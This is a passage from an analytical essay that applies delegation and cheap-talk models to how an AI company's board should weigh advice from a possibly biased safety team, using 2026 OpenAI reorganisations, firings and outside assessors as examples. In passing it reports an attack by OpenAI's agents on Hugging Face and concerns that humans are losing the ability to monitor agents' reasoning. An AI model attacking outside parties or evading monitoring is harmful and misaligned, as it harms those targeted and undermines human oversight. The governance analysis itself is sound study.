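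That lower limit depends heavily on the assumption that the team feels the whole loss. The team's cutoff depends only on the ratio of *R* to *K* + *b*, so a team that gives the harm half the weight the board does behaves like one with a bias of 1, and the board would follow it however large the harm. A team that gives the harm a quarter of the board's weight behaves like one with a bias of 3, and the board should follow it when the loss is 4 but not when the loss is 10. An employee's personal loss from a disaster probably grows more slowly than the harm to everyone else. If so, the team gives the harm less weight as the harm grows, and the model overstates the value of the team's advice on the most dangerous releases.

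In the extreme case, the team wants a release no matter what it finds. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) analyses a two-action game with this kind of sender. If the two sides play only once, the receiver learns nothing. In that case, even a board inclined to release would learn nothing from the team, but it can always use a "no" from a team that shares the loss.

The limit also depends strongly on what the board believed before the tests. With a loss of 4, the limit is 2.2 if the board initially gives the model a 60 per cent chance of being safe, 3.8 at 70 per cent and 7 at 75 per cent. From 80 per cent upward, the board would release without advice and the limit disappears. Garfagnini and colleagues prove that a more optimistic board always tolerates more bias. Directors who disagree about whether to trust the team may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous the model was likely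 to be before the tests.

The linear scores may also make the tests look more informative than they are, because they sometimes leave the team almost certain. With a chance of safety of 0.7 and a loss of 100, even an unbiased team needs a score 43 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one before it would release a model. If no available test can produce evidence that strong, both the team and the board would block every such model, so advice and delegation would again give the same result.

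### A team that leans toward caution

Garfagnini and colleagues cover only teams that lean toward acceptance, but the same formulas work with a negative *b*. A team with a negative *b* fears an unsafe release as much as the board does but values a safe one less. If *b* is −*K* or lower, a safe release brings the team no benefit, so it never recommends release.

A cautious team's "release" is easy to believe, because the team requires more evidence than the board would. The doubtful message is "no", and it matters only if the board would otherwise have released the model. Suppose the chance of safety is 0.9 and the payoffs are again 1 and 4, so that releasing without advice gives the board 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A safe model falls below the team's cutoff with probability *t*² and an unsafe one with probability 2*t* − *t*². For the board to heed a "no", the models below the cutoff have to be bad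 enough on average that blocking them is better than releasing them. With the team's cutoff written in terms of *b*, that requires

*b* ≥ −*K* × [*qK* + (1 − *q*)*R*] / (2*qK*),

which comes to about −0.72. At that point, the team blocks everything below a 94 per cent chance of safety, and it says "no" to 43 per cent of models. Four in five of those are safe. The board is then indifferent between heeding the "no" and releasing anyway, and if the team becomes any more cautious, the board should ignore it.

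Delegating to an unbiased team would give this board 0.62, and delegating to a team with a bias of −0.5 would still give it 0.59. A team with a bias of −0.9 would give it only 0.29, less than the 0.5 it gets by releasing everything, because that team withholds many safe models to stop a few unsafe ones. A board that keeps the decision avoids that loss, but it also loses the benefit of the team's justified warnings, because it can't tell them from the unjustified ones.

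If the board would block the release without advice, it always follows a cautious team's "no", which matches what it already planned to do. It also believes the team's "release", so the advice is useful as long as *b* stays above −*K*. In the first example, where the board starts at 70 per cent and would block, it gets 0.22 when the team's bias is −0.5 and 0.07 when the bias is −0.9, both better than the zero it would get by itself.

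When the possible harm is larger, the board should therefore tolerate less of a lean toward release and more caution from its team. With a 90 per cent chance that the model is safe, the limit on caution moves from −0.72 at a loss of 4 to −0.94 at a loss of 8. Above a loss of 9, the board would block the model by default and should never ignore a "no", however cautious the team is. The board is most likely to ignore a very cautious team on routine updates, where it expects to release and the possible harm is modest.

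### What formal delegation could still add

In this model, an uninformed board facing a yes-or-no decision gains nothing by transferring the formal right to decide. If the team's bias is tolerable, the board gets the same result by following its advice, and keeping the right protects the board if the bias turns out to be too large. The same paper finds a stronger case for advice when the board has its own information, even compared with a rule that requires both sides to agree. An argument for delegation has to rest on something the model leaves out, such as the team's effort, the board's ability to commit itself, or speed.

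Babbling is an equilibrium here too. Garfagnini and colleagues set it aside as unnatural, but Ilinov and colleagues point out that an expert and a principal can get stuck in it when the expert only advises, whereas delegation has a single equilibrium. A board that habitually ignores its safety team might therefore gain from delegating a decision, even though in theory it could get the same result by listening.

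Suppose, in the same example, that waiting for the board to meet reduces the gain from a safe release by a tenth. Following an unbiased team's advice is then worth 0.22 to the board, while letting the team decide at once is still worth 0.26. The difference would be larger for an urgent security fix and close to zero for a launch that was already months away.

Effort changes the comparison because the model assumes the team gets its score without any. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, studied approval decisions, such as drug approval, in which one party pays for research and another evaluates it. They found that giving authority to the party doing the research is socially optimal when research is costly enough. But "socially optimal" here means the highest combined payoff for both parties, so the arrangement might still be worse for the board.

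A board's commitment to let the team decide can matter even if the team can't hide anything. In *Delegation of Learning from Multiple Sources of Information* (Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova, 2025), an expert investigates a two-way decision over time, and the principal sees everything he finds. She can either give up the decision completely or keep the right to end the investigation and decide herself. Keeping that right lets her avoid needless delay, but an expert who expects to be interrupted may change what he investigates first in a way that hurts her. When their interests are close, whether she should give up the right depends on the starting beliefs. When their interests are further apart, keeping it never hurts her.

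## Which conflicts of interest do safety teams have, and how do they affect the choice?

The comparisons so far treat the bias *b* as a single number that the board knows. A real safety team faces several pressures, some toward release and some toward caution, and *b* is their net effect. The board's own interests matter too, because *b* measures how far the team's interests differ from the board's. If directors and safety staff all hold shares that would rise with a launch, that shared interest may be bad for the public, but it doesn't create a conflict between the team and the board.

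### Pressures toward release

A launch bonus makes a safety team less strict, especially if the team keeps the money when the model proves unsafe. In the worked example of a yes-or-no release, a safe model brought a gain of 1 and an unsafe one a loss of 4, so the board wanted to be at least 80 per cent sure the model was safe before releasing it. A bonus worth 1 that the team keeps only if the model proves safe lowers the team's standard to 67 per cent. If the company pays the bonus at launch and never claws it back, the standard falls to 60 per cent, because the bonus also offsets part of the team's loss from an unsafe model.

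Shares seem to be a better incentive because they lose value after a disaster, but they can't fall below zero. An employee whose shares become worthless loses the same amount whether the model harmed a thousand outsiders or a million. The incentive to release is probably strongest when a company is about to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI was in summer 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

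An announced launch date creates a bias toward release, because anyone who wants to delay has to justify it. It also leaves fewer days for testing, which makes the evidence noisier but doesn't change what anyone wants.

The executive who builds the product may also set the safety team's pay, promotions and headcount. The team then has a reason to avoid disappointing that executive. The pressure is greater if staff believe they could be fired for opposing a release, even if nobody has threatened them.

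### Pressures toward caution

If a released model causes an accident, investigators will ask who approved it, whereas wrongly withholding a safe model leaves nothing to investigate. An employee who worries about blame therefore gives more weight to the error of releasing an unsafe model than the board does. In the example, a team that fears an unsafe release twice as much as the board does will want to be 89 per cent sure that the model is safe before approving it, as would a team with a bias of −0.5.

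People whose career is finding dangers may take pride in finding them, and their standing among colleagues outside the company can depend on it. Some hold stricter moral views than their directors. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety staff. The letter they wrote afterwards, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatures suggest that many staff would accept slower progress, but they don't measure the safety team's bias, because the signatories may work anywhere in the company and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed pacing himself.

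Opposite pressures can cancel out and leave a team unbiased, in which case removing one conflict of interest can make the team's decisions worse for the board. Suppose the team that fears an accident twice as much as the board also gets the bonus of 1 for a safe release. Its loss from an accident is now 8 and its gain from a safe release is 2, so it wants to be 80 per cent sure that a release is safe, as the board does. If the bonus is removed, the team goes back to wanting 89 per cent, and the board's payoff from following it falls from 0.26 to 0.22.

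### When the disagreement is about the facts

A team may want the same thing as the board and still disagree because it started with a different estimate of the danger. Suppose both want to be 80 per cent sure that a release is safe, but before any tests the board puts the chance of safety at 70 per cent and the team puts it at 55. A test result that raises the board's estimate to 80 per cent raises the team's only to 68, so the team wants to block the release. To an outsider, the team appears to have a bias of about −0.5.

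The board should respond differently to a conflict of beliefs than to a conflict of interest. New pay rules won't change anyone's estimate of the danger, but a record of past forecasts might, since after a dozen releases it should be clearer whose estimates were closer. Overruling the team also carries a different risk. The team may be right about the danger, in which case the board itself would regret the result, whereas in a conflict of values the board at least gets what it wants.

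### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), citing Wired, describes a memo from the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain would replace him temporarily and report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Chen wrote that the company was training models faster and that release cycles had "come down greatly". He told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions.

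A manager who answers for research as well as safety has a reason to value launches, so the merger probably shifted the team's bias toward release. It may also have improved the team's evidence, as Chen argued. In the worked example, noisy tests made the board worse off by 0.44 and a bias of 1 made it worse off by less than 0.06, so a modest improvement in the evidence could outweigh a bias toward release. Glaese had been head of alignment, the work of making models do what people intend, so she wasn't simply a product executive. Two months after the merger, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jain gave the reasons. A release could evidently still be blocked under the new reporting line, though it isn't known who made that decision.

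Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the team's work among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to Jain. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks. Constantin worried that no single team would have an overall view of the risks, which is a loss of information more than a change in bias.

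Several senior people also left. Axios listed Heidecke, the head of ethics, a former head of mission alignment and a former leader of safety teams. People leave for many reasons, so a list of departures doesn't show whether a team favors release or caution. But if the most cautious staff are the most likely to leave, the remaining team will favor release more, even if no one has changed their mind.

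On 1 October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside research group that investigated a July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and Balesni had worked on the same investigation. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, the dismissals followed an inquiry into a suspected leak about the design of OpenAI's models. Investigators looked at the researchers' phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher.

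OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about the reason. OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information. In a public statement that Financial Express reproduced, it denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally he was fired over how he communicated with METR and gave no details. He believes the real reason was his warnings that humans were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. All three deny leaking anything. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

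The effect on the remaining staff depends on what they believe happened. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers have become afraid to speak. If that is true, the pressure toward release has grown, even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal. Korbak and colleagues have an obvious interest in the dispute, but the company's history gives their claim some support. OpenAI also fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak that he disputed, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

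No public account gives a release decision as the reason the three were fired. The friction Hindustan Times describes was about secrecy. Glaese wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR wouldn't see enough. Both sides say they want humans to be able to monitor advanced models. They value trade secrets and outside scrutiny differently, so this part of the quarrel looks more like a difference of interest than of belief.

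California's attorney general went further in November, alleging in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If so, the board's own aims may be the problem, and a safety team whose aims matched the board's would have the same problem. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations, and that OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The complaint's opening also mostly concerns how OpenAI tested its models, not how it released them.

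### When the board doesn't know the bias

A board that reads all of this still couldn't quantify the team's bias, *b*, or perhaps even tell its sign. This uncertainty always makes delegation worse for the board than the average bias would suggest, because the board's loss from delegating is *b*², where *b* is measured on the scale from no release to full access. For example, if the bias is equally likely to be −0.1 or 0.3, it averages 0.1, but the average loss is 0.05, five times the loss from a bias of exactly 0.1.

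Advice can improve at the same time. Suppose the board knows that the team's bias is 0.2 in size but thinks either direction equally likely. If the team recommends the release it wants, say 0.5, then the right answer is 0.3 if the team leans toward release and 0.7 if it leans toward caution. The board's best guess is the midpoint, 0.5, so it has no reason to adjust the recommendation and the team has no reason to exaggerate.

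This breaks down only near the ends of the scale. A recommendation of 0.05 must come from a cautious team, since a team that leans toward release never wants less than 0.2. The board therefore treats anything below 0.2 as 0.2 and anything above 0.8 as 0.8. Working out the average loss for a bias of size *b* gives *b*² − 4*b*³/3, which is less than the cost of delegation. These figures come from applying that argument to the uniform example:

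| Size of bias | Loss with advice, direction known | Loss with advice, direction unknown | Loss with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.054 | 0.090 |

Dessein's ranking reverses in the first two rows, where the board does better to ask for advice than to delegate, because it can follow the team in the middle of the scale and refuse the extremes. At a bias of 0.30, keeping the decision was already slightly better than delegating, and not knowing the direction of the bias widens the gap. Learning which way the team leaned would make the board worse off, since at a bias of 0.2 it would switch to delegation and lose 0.040 instead of 0.029. This result is fragile because it depends on the two directions being equally likely. A board that strongly suspected one of them would start to adjust the team's recommendations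 again.

A board often knows which way its safety team would be biased, but not whether the team is biased at all. In *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, John Morgan and Phillip Stocken (2003) studied a similar case, in which investors can't tell whether an analyst has a reason to talk up a share. They found that any doubt about the analyst's incentives rules out full honesty. An analyst with no reason to talk up the share can sometimes credibly report bad news, but never good news.

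The same pattern appears if the board thinks the team is equally likely to have no bias or to lean toward release by 0.6. When the right level of release is below about 0.59, an unbiased team can report it exactly, because a biased team would never ask for so little. Above that point, the two kinds of team send the same message and the board chooses 0.59, so even an unbiased team can never persuade it that a model deserves full access. The board's average loss is 0.057, compared with 0.083 if it decides without advice and 0.18 if it delegates. If the board were certain of the bias, the team's advice would be worthless.

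The result is less dramatic for a yes-or-no choice. In the worked example, suppose the team's bias is equally likely to be 0 or 5. The board would ignore a team it knew had a bias of 5. When it doesn't know the bias, following the team is worth 0.10 on average, so the board approves what the team recommends, and delegation would again give the same result. If the board could find out the bias first, it would get 0.13 on average.

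### An adviser with a reputation to protect

A team can slant its advice even when it has no stake in the release. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen (2006) found in *Reputational Cheap Talk* that experts who care only about seeming well informed generally don't report everything they know.

Suppose everyone starts out 90 per cent sure that a model is safe. The team's tests are equally likely to be always right or no better than a coin toss, and the team doesn't know which. The tests indicate danger. That lowers the chance that the model is safe to 75 per cent, below the 80 per cent the board wants, so the board should block the release. But the team knows the model is still probably safe. If it warns the board, it will turn out to be wrong three times in four and look incompetent. If it keeps quiet, it will probably look right. A team that cares only about its reputation will therefore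 keep quiet, and the board won't know that it should block the release.

This example assumes that the board eventually learns whether the model was safe. If the board blocks a release because of a warning, nobody may ever find out, and then the warning can't be proved wrong. In that case, the same wish to look competent could push the team toward caution. Delegating the decision doesn't solve the problem in either case, because the board will judge the team's decisions by the same results.

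Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) considers an adviser who shares the decision-maker's aims, but the decision-maker isn't sure of that and will rely on the adviser again later. To look unbiased, the adviser avoids saying what a biased adviser would say, even when it is true. If the later decision matters enough, the first piece of advice conveys no information.

A safety team with a reputation for opposing every launch might approve a doubtful update so that the board will believe its warning about the next major model. A team that outsiders accuse of serving the executives might object to a release it thinks is fine. Lasting delegation would remove this motive, since a team that decides for itself doesn't need the board to believe it, but the motive would return if the board reviewed the arrangement every year.

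### Pay, tenure and reporting lines

Separating a safety team's pay from launches removes its most direct incentive to approve a release. But as the earlier arithmetic showed, this can also leave nothing to offset the team's fear of blame. The company could instead pay a bonus only after a year without serious harm, which would still reward a release, but not one that goes wrong. The team would still receive the bonus, however, if the harm took longer than a year to appear or nobody traced it back to the model.

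Protected tenure addresses the fear of dismissal. If only the board can dismiss senior safety staff, an executive can't fire them for opposing a release. But the protection can't be absolute, because it would also cover a team that is far too cautious or has actually leaked secrets. Even without protected tenure, written reasons and clear rules of conduct would help somewhat. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that employees know what is allowed. Vague rules can deter careful employees from doing things the company never meant to forbid.

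If the head of safety reports directly to the board, the executive who wants the launch no longer controls that person's pay and promotion. The main argument against this separation is Chen's case for merging safety with research. A team outside development may hear about problems late, and its evidence will be weaker. A company could try to get both benefits by having safety staff work alongside researchers every day while the board sets the safety staff's pay and chooses their leader. The directors would need to know enough about the team's work to judge it.

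### A second adviser with the opposite bias

A board can consult a second expert with the opposite bias instead of trying to remove the first one's. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a decision-maker who hears two fully informed experts one after the other before choosing from a continuous scale. They found that consulting the second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions and never helps if they are biased in the same direction. With opposing biases, a further round in which one expert can rebut the other may bring out the whole truth. If the first expert wants a wide release and exaggerates, a second who wants the same will let the exaggeration pass, while one who wants a narrow release has a reason to correct it.

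On this reasoning, a board with a cautious safety team should also hear from the product executives, and a board whose safety team leans toward release should look for a sceptic.

The advantage of a second adviser largely disappears when the only choice is to release or not. In the worked example, suppose one adviser has a bias of 1 and recommends release when a model is at least 67 per cent likely to be safe, while another has a bias of −0.5 and requires 89 per cent. Both have seen the same tests. Between those figures, the first always wants a release and the second always wants a block, so neither will say anything that helps the other's case, and the board learns only that they disagree. Models in that range are safe 79 per cent of the time on average, just short of the 80 per cent the board requires, so it blocks them all and gets 0.22, the same as with the cautious adviser alone. A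 second adviser can still help if the board is unsure of the first one's bias, or if the second brings evidence of its own.

Outside assessors might bring such evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. These assessors' work and reputation depend on finding problems, but they also depend on OpenAI for access, so it isn't obvious which way they would be biased. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols, including conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, so the company has at least recognised that its assessors can have conflicts too.

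An assessor can correct the safety team only if it can see what the team sees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A frightened employee is unlikely to speak up on those terms. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over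 time.

### Who gets a post that carries a veto

A veto for the head of safety is meant to stop executives from ignoring cautious advice. One objection is that it changes who gets the job. Executives may tolerate a sharp critic who can only advise them, but if the head of safety can stop a launch, they will look for someone who rarely would. The board therefore has to compare two different people, one with a veto and one who can only advise. The adviser may be more useful if he or she spots problems that the other would miss.

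In the worked example, suppose the executives would accept an unbiased head of safety as an adviser, but would give a veto only to someone with a bias of 3, who stops a release when the chance of safety is below 50 per cent. The veto-holder is worth 0.05 to the board. The adviser is worth 0.26 when the executives listen and −0.5 when they ignore the advice and release the model regardless, so the adviser is better only if they listen at least 72 per cent of the time. Executives who would give a veto only to a lenient person probably wouldn't listen to a strict adviser that often.

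The objection is stronger if the veto-holder is incompetent as well as lenient, because someone who doesn't notice dangers won't veto a release over them. It is weaker if the board appoints the head of safety itself, because the executives then can't choose who reviews their decisions. The directors would still have to recognise a good head of safety, and most of them can't check that person's work.

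## How does the board's own expertise change the choice?

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that the board knows only what the safety team tells it about a release, but real directors know more. A former regulator may have a good idea of how a government would respond to an accident, and someone who once ran an AI laboratory may be able to judge the test results herself.

The former regulator knows something that the team hasn't studied and that affects which release is right, so a board has to combine her knowledge with the team's. The former laboratory head can offer an independent but fallible judgement of the question the team is already trying to answer, which a board can use to check the team.

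### When the board knows something the team doesn't

*Allocation of Decision-making Authority* (Harris and Raviv, 2005) studies a chief executive and a division manager deciding how much to invest. Each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, and the manager prefers larger investments. The executive delegates more often when the manager's information matters more, and less often when her own matters more. *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (Harris and Raviv, 2004) applies this approach to company boards, where the insiders are company employees and the outside directors represent the shareholders.

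Suppose the right release, on a scale from no release to full access, is *x* + *y*. The team knows *x*, which depends on how dangerous the model is. The board knows *y*, an adjustment for law, markets or public risk. Neither can prove what it knows, and the team again wants a release wider by *b*. If the board decides, it uses *y* exactly but learns only which range *x* lies in. If the team decides, it uses *x* exactly, adds *b*, and learns only which range *y* lies in. The board then has its own reason to misreport, since understating *y* would offset the *b* it expects the team to add.

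The right to decide should therefore go to the side whose information matters more, with an allowance for bias. Let *x* vary over a stretch of length 1, as before, and let *y* vary over a stretch of length *w*. If the board has to allocate the decision before it learns *y*, the earlier loss formulas give the value of *w* above which it should keep the decision:

| Bias *b* | Board should keep the decision if *w* is above |
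|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.27 | 0.35 |

As the bias approaches zero, the limit approaches 1, so the decision goes to whichever side knows more. At a bias of 0.29, the limit reaches zero and the board should keep the decision even if it knows nothing, as in the basic model. Harris and Raviv reach similar conclusions in their fuller model, where directors have to make an effort to learn *y*. If learning it doesn't take too much effort, outside directors should control the board when the two sides' information matters about equally. If the bias is very small, control should go to the side with the more important information.

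A director's knowledge of how regulators might react probably varies less between releases than the danger of the models does. If so, *w* is small, and the board's separate knowledge is seldom reason enough to withhold the decision from a mildly biased team.

### The case for insider control

A board with the right to decide can also wait until it has learned *y* before choosing whether to delegate, but this flexibility can hurt it. With a bias of 0.1 and a *w* of 0.2, for example, a board that never learned *y* would always delegate and lose 0.013 on average, of which 0.010 comes from the team's bias and 0.003 from nobody using *y*.

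Now suppose the directors learn that *y* is 0. They can't convince the team of that, because the team knows they would like to understate *y*. A team that expected to receive every decision would assume an average *y* of 0.1, add its own bias of 0.1 and overshoot by 0.2. The board's loss would then be 0.040, compared with 0.031 if it decided for itself on the team's advice, so it keeps the decision. In equilibrium, the board delegates only when *y* is above about 0.05, and its average loss is 0.017. The directors' knowledge has made the result worse, because it tempts them to keep decisions that, on average, they would do better to leave to the team.

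Harris and Raviv show that informed outside directors generally delegate too rarely, so shareholders can be better off if insiders control the board. This benefit is clearest when the insiders' information is so much more important than the outside directors' (at least six times, measured by its standard deviation) that outside directors would always delegate. Insiders who control the board can instead let the outside directors decide when the insiders' own information favors doing so.

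Greater bias in the team can even lead the board to delegate more. In the example, raising the team's bias from 0.05 to 0.08 increases the share of decisions that the board delegates from 76 to 82 per cent, because the team's decisions get worse as its bias grows, but its advice gets worse faster.

All of this depends on *y* being soft information. If the directors are concerned about a legal risk, they can give the team a written opinion. The team would then know *y*, and the board would lose only 0.010 by delegating. A board with separate knowledge should try to put it in a form the team can check before concluding that the directors must decide themselves.

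### When the board can read the tests itself

A second test score matters in a different way, most clearly when the only choice is to release or not. Garfagnini and colleagues analysed a principal who sees her own test score, which is as informative as the agent's and independent of it given the product's true quality. She blocks the product if her score is bad enough, accepts it if her score is good enough, and follows the agent if her score is inconclusive.

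In the worked example of a yes-or-no release, the model has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, a safe release brings a gain of 1 and an unsafe one a loss of 4. The team has a bias of 1, and the board has a second reading of its own. The board blocks the release if its reading puts the chance of safety below 70 per cent, and releases the model if its reading puts the chance above 96 per cent, whatever the team says. Between 70 and 96 per cent, it follows the team's recommendation. Without a team, it would release the model once the chance reached 80 per cent.

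The table applies the paper's equations to the worked example, for a team that leans toward release and for a cautious one.

| Who decides | Board's payoff, team bias 1 | Board's payoff, team bias −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The team alone | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| The board alone, on its own reading | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Both have to approve | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| The board, after a yes-or-no recommendation | 0.33 | 0.33 |
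| The board, if it could see both readings | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An uninformed board gets the same result from following the team as from delegating to it. A board with its own reading does clearly better by keeping the decision, because full delegation leaves the board's evidence unused. It can also use advice that an uninformed board would have to ignore. At a bias of 5, for example, a board with its own reading gets 0.28 by listening to the team and 0.26 by ignoring it.

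A board could also look at its own reading first and delegate only if that reading is inconclusive. Li and Suen analysed this arrangement, called conditional delegation, in *Delegating Decisions to Experts* (2004). The team infers from the handover that the board is unsure and takes that into account. Garfagnini and colleagues show that the result is exactly the same as with a yes-or-no recommendation. Under both arrangements, the board keeps the same cases for itself and the team applies the same standard to the rest.

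They then prove that the board can do better still if the team reports in more than two grades, for example "block", "borderline" and "release". More grades don't help an uninformed board, because it would either release every borderline model or block every one. A board with its own assessment can release a borderline model when that assessment is favorable and block it otherwise. But the gain may be tiny. In the example with a bias of 1, a third grade raises the board's payoff from 0.329 to 0.332, which hardly justifies redesigning the safety report.

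### Why requiring two approvals can backfire

A company might require both the safety team and the board to approve each release. Garfagnini and colleagues prove that this leaves the board worse off than if the team only advised it, even though requiring both approvals looks stricter than letting the board overrule the team.

Each side considers only the cases in which its own answer changes the outcome. If both must approve, the team's approval matters only when the board approves too. The board's reading is then good or excellent, so the team can approve on weaker evidence of its own. If the team only advises, its recommendation has no effect when the board's reading is excellent, because the board will release the model anyway. The recommendation matters only when the board is unsure and a mistake is more likely, so the team is more careful.

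In the example, the team with a bias of 1 recommends release when its own evidence implies at least a 45 per cent chance of safety. If the board also has to approve, the team lowers its threshold to 38 per cent. The board's payoff hardly changes, because requiring the team's agreement also stops a few bad releases.

The paper covers only agents who lean toward acceptance, but the same equations give a larger loss for a cautious team. When both have to approve, a team with a bias of −0.5 also relaxes its standard, from 91 to 83 per cent. But it can now stop releases for which the board has strong evidence, and the share of safe models that the company releases falls from 65 to 51 per cent. The share of unsafe models released also falls, from 10 to 6 per cent.

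That is a bad exchange by the board's own values, but someone who counts the harm from an unsafe release twice as heavily as the board does would prefer the rule with two approvals. A regulator who thinks boards undervalue harm to outsiders could therefore reasonably require that rule, at least where the safety team is cautious.

### How expertise can worsen the advice

A team with a bias of 1 that decides alone requires a 67 per cent chance of safety before it releases a model. When it advises a board that has a second reading, its standard drops to 45 per cent, because it expects the board to catch some of its mistakes. If the team had kept to 67 per cent, the board would have got 0.36 instead of 0.33. The second reading is still well worth having in this case, but the change in the team's behaviour reduces its value.

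Something similar can happen on a continuous scale. Garfagnini and colleagues cite a result by Moreno de Barreda that, in the uniform example with squared losses, the agent's advice gets worse as the principal's own signal becomes more precise. This is probably because the principal's evidence moves her choice back toward the truth, which makes exaggeration less risky for the agent. Garfagnini and colleagues also cite Chen (2009), who found that when the two sides' information is correlated, the agent's messages may no longer follow a simple order, so a stronger recommendation need not mean a safer model. But Seidmann (1990) gave examples in which the listener's private information helps communication.

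A knowledgeable board may also discourage people from sharing what they know. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2003), a manager decides whether to show the board what he knows about a risky project. He can withhold the information but can't falsify it, because the board can check it later. If he shares it, he gets better advice. But the board also learns more about his ability and may dismiss him, whereas he would keep his job if it learned nothing new. Closer monitoring gives him more reason to keep quiet, so the board may do better to commit in advance to monitoring him less.

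An executive who runs model training could face the same choice over an embarrassing incident log, and so could a head of safety whose team missed the problem in its first round of tests. A lay director who reads the log may learn only that something went wrong, while an expert may also see who was at fault.

Adams and Ferreira discuss separating the board's advising and monitoring roles, as several European countries do with a management board and a supervisory board, so that a manager can seek advice without revealing information that could be used against him. An AI company could have one director work with the safety team on its assessments and other directors review the team's performance. The argument for a generally friendlier board is weaker for an AI company. The board in the model looks after shareholders, who bear the cost of a bad project, and nobody represents the outsiders whom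 a dangerous release would harm.

### Choosing directors who lean toward the team

Harris and Raviv take the outside directors' aims as given, but in *Authority, Consensus and Governance*, Chakraborty and Yılmaz (2009) let the shareholders choose those aims. The company has to accept or reject a project worth *x* − *y*. Management knows *x* and gets an extra private benefit from going ahead, while the board knows *y*. The shareholders decide how much of management's bias the board should share. Management tells a sympathetic board more, but that board also approves more projects that the shareholders would reject.

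The same reasoning can apply inside a company if the full board takes the place of the shareholders, an expert committee of directors takes the place of the board, and the safety team takes the place of management. If *x* varies over a stretch of length 1 and *y* over a wide enough one, the best committee depends on the team's bias as follows:

- Up to about 0.17, the committee should share the team's aims completely.
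- Above about 0.35, it should share the full board's aims, although it will then learn nothing from the team.
- Between those figures, its aims should lie somewhere between the board's and the team's.

Chakraborty and Yılmaz work through an example in which the team's bias is 3/16, or about 0.19, and the best committee has a bias of 5/32, or about 0.16. With that committee, the team can report in four grades, instead of two with an unbiased committee. On the loss scale used earlier, and up to a common factor, the full board loses 0.056 with an unbiased committee, 0.0352 with one that agrees with the team completely, and 0.0345 with the best compromise. Almost all of the gain comes from choosing directors whom the team will talk to frankly, rather than from fine-tuning those directors' views.

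Their main result is that shareholders who can choose the board's leaning never do strictly better by giving management the right to decide. If management decides and the board only advises, the best board for shareholders is one that reaches what they call consensus with management, meaning that each side accepts every final decision given what it has learned. It then makes no difference who has the right to decide, so the board could hold it instead. Once the board holds it, shareholders no longer have to insist on consensus and may be able to choose a board that suits them better.

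Insider control can therefore help shareholders who are stuck with a particular board, as in Harris and Raviv's model, but it offers no advantage to shareholders who can choose their directors well. This result also depends on detailed communication, and Chakraborty and Yılmaz note that it fails if the two sides can tell each other only yes or no.

They assume that management is biased toward investing, whereas a safety team may be biased toward blocking. The algebra still works if we swap "release" and "block" and replace *x* and *y* with 1 − *x* and 1 − *y*. A team biased toward blocking is then mathematically equivalent to a manager biased toward investing, and because the distributions are uniform, the result still holds with the matching limits on *y*. So a board with a cautious safety team should do at least as well by giving the decision to a committee of fairly cautious directors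 as by giving it to the team.

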